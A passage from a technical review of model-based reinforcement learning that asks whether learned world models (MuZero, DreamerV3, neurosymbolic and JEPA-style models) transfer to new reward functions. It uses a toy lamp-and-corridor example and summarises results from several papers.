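Suppose the features in the five-cell corridor record which cell each step ends in and whether the lamp is then lit, and the stored policy is "go to the middle". In cell 1 with the lamp dark, going right leads to cell 2 and then cell 3, so the feature totals are 1 for cell 2, 0.9 for cell 3 and 0 for the lamp. If a new goal gives a reward of 2 for entering cell 2 and 1 for entering cell 3, the Q-value of "right" is $2 + 0.9 = 2.9$.

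For the goal "lamp on", "right" has a Q-value of 0. "Toggle" has a Q-value of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$, because the lamp would stay lit while the agent walked to the middle, so the agent toggles. With the lamp lit, walking into the wall has a Q-value of 2.71 and going right only 1.9, so the agent stays in cell 1 and earns 10, the maximum. The stored policy's successor features were enough to find the best behaviour, even though that policy never touched the lamp.

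They aren't enough in the corridor with the passage, where "left" from cell 2 leads to cell 5 only if the lamp is lit. If the agent has to reach cell 5 from cell 2 with the lamp dark, every action has a Q-value of 0. The agent must toggle the lamp and then go left, which departs from the stored policy twice, and the Q-values account for only one departure. A planner with an accurate one-step model would find the route. Storing successor features for several policies helps if one of those policies already goes left from cell 2.

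Exploration without reward changes the training data but not the loss. The agent might, for instance, receive a bonus for reaching situations in which the predictions of several dynamics networks differ. It would then toggle the lamp often enough to record what happens. But if the world model is still trained only to predict the old reward, its encoder can merge lit and dark states however many toggles the data contains. Exploration therefore needs a loss that also covers the observations.

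### New levels and new tasks

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest test of extra signals in MuZero. It separately measures two things that people often call generalisation: performance on new levels, where the layout changes but the reward works the same way, and performance on new tasks, where the reward function changes.

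To test agents on new levels, Anand and colleagues used Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games with program-generated levels. Agents trained on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames, then played levels they hadn't seen. The researchers added three losses to MuZero, one at a time. One was a reconstruction loss, with an extra penalty for the worst pixel to keep the decoder from leaving out small objects. Another was a contrastive loss, which trained the model to distinguish the real future observation from unrelated ones. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the lowest possible in each game and 1 is the highest.

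| Agent | Mean score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, no model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a MuZero-like model, no planning | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.64 |

All three losses did more than speed up learning. Among agents with equal scores on the training levels, those trained with an added loss generally did better on new levels. But this benefit depended on varied data. With only 10 training levels, the added losses made almost no difference.

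Anand and colleagues also fitted a decoder to plain MuZero without letting the decoder's errors change the agent. This is better evidence of what reward training alone retains than the pictures in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, which came from models trained to produce them. In the game Chaser, the decoder could place the player's character precisely at the current step but not after five imagined steps. When reconstruction also trained the latent state, the decoder could still locate the character after those steps. The comparison is visual and covers two games. Still, plain MuZero seems to have learned poor dynamics even for the character's position, which affects its reward.

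The tests on new tasks used Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as picking up or pushing an object. Agents trained on 10 or 45 tasks at once and were then tested on new ones, first without further training and then with 10 million steps of fine-tuning.

| Success on new tasks | 10 training tasks, at once | 10 training tasks, fine-tuned | 45 training tasks, at once | 45 training tasks, fine-tuned |
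|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 6.8% | 80.1% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| MuZero | 26.5% | 94.1% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 25.0% | 97.5% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

Reconstruction made almost no difference to immediate success. Agents with reconstruction scored slightly higher at the end of fine-tuning, but Anand and colleagues found no benefit when they counted failures throughout fine-tuning. Pretrained agents learned the new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch.

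However, the agent in the immediate test received neither the new reward function nor examples of it, so the test doesn't show whether the model can serve a new reward. The agent had to guess the task from the picture and plan with its old reward and value heads. Even a perfect model of the arm could fail this way. Anand and colleagues list this lack of reward information among their explanations, since even in fine-tuning the agent must first discover what earns reward. They also suspect that the latent state over-represents features of the training tasks, that 15 frames of history are too few to infer a task, and that experience gathered for the old tasks doesn't cover what the new ones need. A decoder wouldn't have fixed that last problem, because the decoder was trained on the same experience. To remedy it, they suggest a phase of exploration before training on tasks.

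### Extra losses when data are scarce

The gains on Procgen don't carry over to every setting, even with the reward unchanged. For a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, Popovici (2025) trained MuZero for only 100,000 steps in each of three Atari games. Adding a self-prediction loss improved the average score in Pong and Breakout, but adding a reconstruction loss improved it in neither. In Ms. Pacman, plain MuZero beat both variants.

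The weight on the added loss also affected scores, but not consistently. Popovici tried six weights in Pong, from 0.5 to 16, and as the weight increased, scores rose, fell and rose again for both losses. The weights that worked best in Pong didn't reliably work in the other games. Some of this variation is probably noise, since Popovici used ten runs per setting in Pong and five elsewhere, and cites advice that such single-game comparisons need 20 to 30. The plain agent averaged 7.4 in Pong, whereas the EfficientZero paper reported −6.7 for its own. That gap is a third of the possible range, so implementation details can matter as much as the choice of loss.

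Reconstruction may have done worse because predicting whole images is a lot to learn from so little data. In Pong, the decoder drew the score and boundary lines first and the ball and paddles only later in training. But reconstruction helped most of Hamrick and colleagues' agents start improving sooner, so scarce data isn't always a reason to avoid it.

DreamerV3 depends on reconstruction far more than MuZero does. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, stopped the reconstruction loss from training the latent state. DreamerV3 then had to learn that state mainly from reward, and it failed badly. Their tasks give reward only on success, so an agent that hasn't yet succeeded gets almost no information from reward. A second model, also trained to predict the agent's coordinates or the positions of boxes, did as well without reconstruction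 as with it. Another training target can therefore replace reconstruction if it is rich enough.

### Rewards written over named properties

That second model is an example of a neurosymbolic world model, which combines a learned latent state with properties that people can name. Tamassia and colleagues start from DreamerV3 and replace its reward head. A small network first predicts a probability for each possible value of the named properties $s$, and a known rule then converts these into a reward:

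$$p(r \mid z, h) = \sum_{s} p(r \mid s)\; p(s \mid z, h)$$

Here $z$ and $h$ are the random and deterministic parts of Dreamer's latent state. To change the goal, the user replaces the rule $p(r \mid s)$ and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If the properties are the agent's coordinates and the goal is one cell of a grid, the probability of reward is the probability that the agent is in the goal's column times the probability that it is in the goal's row. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72.

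Multiplying the column and row probabilities assumes that errors in the two coordinates are independent, which could mislead a planner. If the model can't tell whether the agent is in column 1, row 1 or in column 2, row 2, it gives each column and each row a probability of 0.5. It then predicts a reward with probability 0.25 for a goal in column 1, row 2, where the agent can't be.

Tamassia and colleagues trained the models on one goal in each of five environments: two grids of four rooms, two three-dimensional versions seen from the agent's viewpoint, and the puzzle Sokoban. The named properties were the agent's position or, in Sokoban, the positions of the boxes. They leave out parts of the state, such as the direction the agent faces, which stays in the latent state. Some models learned from the true properties at every step, and others only at selected places, such as the centres of the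 rooms.

The test goals were on the opposite side of the map. Using tree search with 256 expansions per move and no further learning, fully supervised models succeeded in 75.6% of episodes and partly supervised ones in 69.6%. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%. Each type of model was tested on 135 episodes, nine per challenge, so the gap between full supervision and the simulator is about five episodes. Most failures were on distant goals, where the search itself often couldn't reach far enough ahead.

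In a further test, they trained a new policy inside the frozen world model, again without interacting further with the environment. The fully supervised models adapted almost immediately to all five new goals. The partly supervised models struggled only in the larger three-dimensional environment.

Tamassia and colleagues ran the same test on DreamerV3. This is one of the closest published tests of frozen dynamics with a new reward. They relabelled DreamerV3's stored experience with the new rewards, fitted new reward and episode-end predictors, and trained a new policy. With the world model frozen, DreamerV3 failed on all five goals. When the whole model kept training, it adapted only in the smaller grid. Two of these failures are hard to interpret, because DreamerV3 had never reliably learned the original task in the larger grid or in Sokoban.

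A neurosymbolic model trained without supervision of its properties had the same trouble with the original tasks. It used the same kind of relabelled data as DreamerV3, yet it adapted in four of the five environments. Missing information in the data therefore can't fully explain DreamerV3's failures. Perhaps a reward predictor needs fewer examples of success when it has to rely on a few variables.

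The method works only for goals that the chosen properties can express. If the properties in the corridor include the cell but not the lamp, the user cannot write a reward for "lamp on", even if the latent state records the lamp. The properties also need supervision to give them their intended meaning. A model that learns only from reward may confuse two places that were equivalent under the old goal, and it would then reward the wrong one when the goal moves. The designer therefore needs to know which variables the later goals will involve, though not the goals themselves.

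### Reusing the dynamics of the background

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *BRICKS-WM*, keep part of the dynamics instead of changing the reward rule. Their model splits the latent state into one part for the agent's body and another for the background. A third, small vector, the interface $z$, carries the effect of the body on the background. The two parts then advance separately:

$$s^{\text{agent}}_t \sim p\left(s^{\text{agent}}_t \mid s^{\text{agent}}_{t-1}, a_{t-1}\right), \qquad s^{\text{back}}_t \sim p\left(s^{\text{back}}_t \mid s^{\text{back}}_{t-1}, z_{t-1}\right)$$

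The background dynamics never receive the action or the state of the body directly, so another body can use them if it learns to produce suitable interface vectors. For a new task, Zhang and colleagues freeze the core of the background dynamics and reuse the encoder. They train new agent dynamics, a new interface and new reward heads from scratch, and use a small adapter network to correct mismatches at the interface.

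The tests used four tasks in which simulated bodies walk, run or hop. The table gives returns after 500,000 steps in the new task.

| New task | Background from Walker Walk | Background from Walker Run | Background from Cheetah Run | Background from Hopper Hop | DreamerV3 from scratch | TD-MPC2 from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | – | 940 | 780 | 653 | 958 | 952 |
| Walker Run | 746 | – | 318 | 309 | 636 | 662 |
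| Cheetah Run | 722 | 566 | – | 598 | 821 | 455 |
| Hopper Hop | 321 | 97 | 249 | – | 281 | 194 |

Reuse worked well between walking and running with the same body. Results were mixed with other bodies, and the walker got less than half its usual return on running when it reused a background from Cheetah Run or Hopper Hop. The two columns on the right come from different designs, so they don't isolate the effect of reusing the background.

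The frozen part is also a small share of what an agent needs to know. In these tasks the background is mostly the floor, which appears to move as the camera follows the body. When Zhang and colleagues disturbed the interface vector in Cheetah Run, background pixels changed about four to five times as often as body pixels, which is good evidence that the split worked. But the agent relearned how its own body moves even when only the reward changed, as between walking and running with the same body. The experiments show that a model can keep one part of its dynamics while the rest trains again, but not that a full set of frozen dynamics can serve a new reward.

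### The cost of keeping more

The drawback of keeping more of the environment is objective mismatch. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction may waste capacity on irrelevant visual details in richer scenes, as it did on the distractor in Vakalis's experiments.

This problem motivated designs that separate distractions from what the task needs. Fu and colleagues' task-informed abstractions (2021) use one model for features that predict reward and a second for the rest of the image, so the first doesn't need capacity for the background. In Wang and colleagues' denoised models (2022), the agent plans using only information that is both under its control and relevant to the reward. Both approaches use the current reward to decide what counts as a distraction. In the corridor, the agent can control the lamp, but the lamp has no effect on the reward, so a denoised model would drop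 it. These designs can therefore make a model worse for goals not known during training, even though they make it more robust for the known goal.

Another option is to use the encoder from a large vision model already trained on many kinds of images. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) tried this with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on ten control tasks. They froze the vision model and trained a linear layer to pass its output to the agent. In most cases, agents that trained their own encoder from scratch learned at least as fast. The pretrained encoders also didn't help when colours, sizes or objects differed from those in training.

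Even encoders pretrained on images from the same tasks did not speed up learning. Schneider and colleagues found that world models that learned their own encoders were generally more accurate and accumulated less error in their reward predictions over long rollouts. A general image encoder may well contain the positions of objects, but in a form that makes their movement hard to predict. The study changed the appearance of the tasks but not their rewards, so it leaves open whether pretrained features would help with a new goal.

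### New goals for models that never used reward

If reward training were the only reason for failure, a model trained without reward should handle any goal in the same environment. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested five such models, including LeWM. Each model learned from recordings of an expert performing one of four base tasks, then had to plan for a different goal in the same environment. In Avoid-T, a variant of the block-pushing task Push-T, the agent only has to move around without touching the block.

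Nam and colleagues made sure that every position and action in the eight variants lies within the range of the expert recordings, though the combinations of the two are rare or absent. For example, when the expert is far from the block, it nearly always moves toward it, so the recordings contain few examples of moving away.

A model can exploit this habit instead of learning what actions do. If the expert follows a policy $\pi$, the recorded transitions follow

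$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,da$$

where $T$ is the transition kernel. Suppose the expert in the corridor always goes right from cell 1. A model that predicts "cell 2" for every action in cell 1 makes no errors on the recordings, even though it ignores the action completely. To look for this, Nam and colleagues changed the action given to trained models while holding the state fixed. Predictions changed less in places where the expert's goal had most restricted its behaviour. They point out that a small change isn't necessarily a wrong prediction, but the pattern fits the shortcut.

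To find out whether the encoder was at fault, they also trained models that received the true state instead of images. In open space, these models planned at least as well for the new goals as for the base tasks. When the new goal involved contact with objects, planning always got worse, and the error of long rollouts often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. No encoder could have discarded information in these models, so the dynamics must have been wrong for combinations that the data didn't cover.

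Models that learned from images had further problems, even in open space. In TwoRoom, where an agent moves between two rooms, only the agent's position changes, and every test image resembles the training images. These models predicted the new paths more accurately than the old ones but planned worse, while planning with the true state worked about as well as before. The latent states probably contained the position, but distances between them did not correspond well to distances in the room.

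### Choosing between imagined plans

Many models without a reward head handle new goals as LeWM does, by ranking action sequences according to how close their predicted outcomes are to a goal image in the latent space. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (September 2026), Zhang and Li checked these rankings by executing the candidate sequences in a simulator.

The experiments used two released models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, which share a pretrained image encoder. The table shows JEPA-WM's results on 144 episodes per task, using a small search. Regret is 0 if the model always ranks the best of the final 64 candidates first and 1 if it does no better than a random choice. In the last column, the model scores an image of the real outcome instead of its own prediction.

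| Task | Some candidate succeeds | Top-ranked one succeeds | Random one succeeds | Regret, imagined outcome | Regret, real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Push-T | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Wall | 36.1% | 29.9% | 3.9% | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The models chose better than chance in all three tasks but passed over many plans that would have worked. In PointMaze, where a ball rolls through a maze, replacing predicted outcomes with real ones removes nearly all the regret, so the main fault is in the predicted dynamics. In Push-T this replacement barely helps, because even with perfect dynamics the planner would have a poor measure of how close it is to the goal.

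These faults do not show up in the usual success rate. JEPA-WM succeeded in 91% of PointMaze episodes when it used a larger search and replanned every few steps. Without replanning, the top-ranked final candidate from the same large search did no better than a random one (75.7% against 76.9%), because most of the final candidates were similar and good. On a fourth task, reaching past a wall with a robot arm, the model's ranking of its final candidates was barely distinguishable from chance. Zhang and Li trained new scoring networks for two of the tasks. These networks ranked fixed sets of candidates better but did not raise the success rate.

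### Missing from the loss or missing from the data

Some of these models lack information because the loss never required it, and others have inaccurate dynamics because the data never covered the relevant actions. The corridor example shows why a designer has to address both problems. Suppose the lamp is lit at the start of half the episodes, and the later goal is "lamp on".

| Training loss | An expert who never toggles the lamp | Exploration that toggles it often |
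|---|---|---|
| reward only | the encoder may drop the lamp, and the model never sees a toggle | the encoder may still drop the lamp |
| reward and reconstruction | the encoder records the lamp, but the model can't know what "toggle" does | the model can learn both |

In the lower left case, a probe would find the lamp, but the planner would still fail. The remedy is more varied experience, since a stronger reconstruction loss would only make the encoder record the lamp more precisely.

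Contact tasks in AnyGoal resemble the lower left case, because the models had the true state but lacked examples. Plain MuZero's blurred predictions in Chaser look more like a fault of the loss, since adding reconstruction to the same kind of training improved them. In Meta-World, the data or the loss could be at fault, because MuZero's data and most of its training signal came from the old tasks, and adding reconstruction changed only the signal. Training the same agents on exploratory data, with and without reconstruction, and then giving them the new reward would help separate the two. The LoCA tests raise another possibility, that an agent has the information and the dynamics but keeps outdated reward predictions.

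Nam and colleagues argue that the data may not need to cover every combination of state and action, which is impossible in most environments. If each variable's next value depends on only a few variables, the data need to cover only the combinations of those few. The corridor has 30 combinations of cell, lamp state and action. Movement depends only on the cell and the action, which gives 15 combinations, and the lamp's next state depends only on its current state and the action, which gives six. Fifteen well-chosen transitions can cover both sets, which is enough provided that the model learns the two rules separately.

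Contact between objects breaks this separation, as the passage does in the corridor. With the passage, the result of moving "left" from cell 2 depends on the lamp, so the agent has to try that move with the lamp both lit and dark. An expert whose only goal is the middle cell would never try that move.
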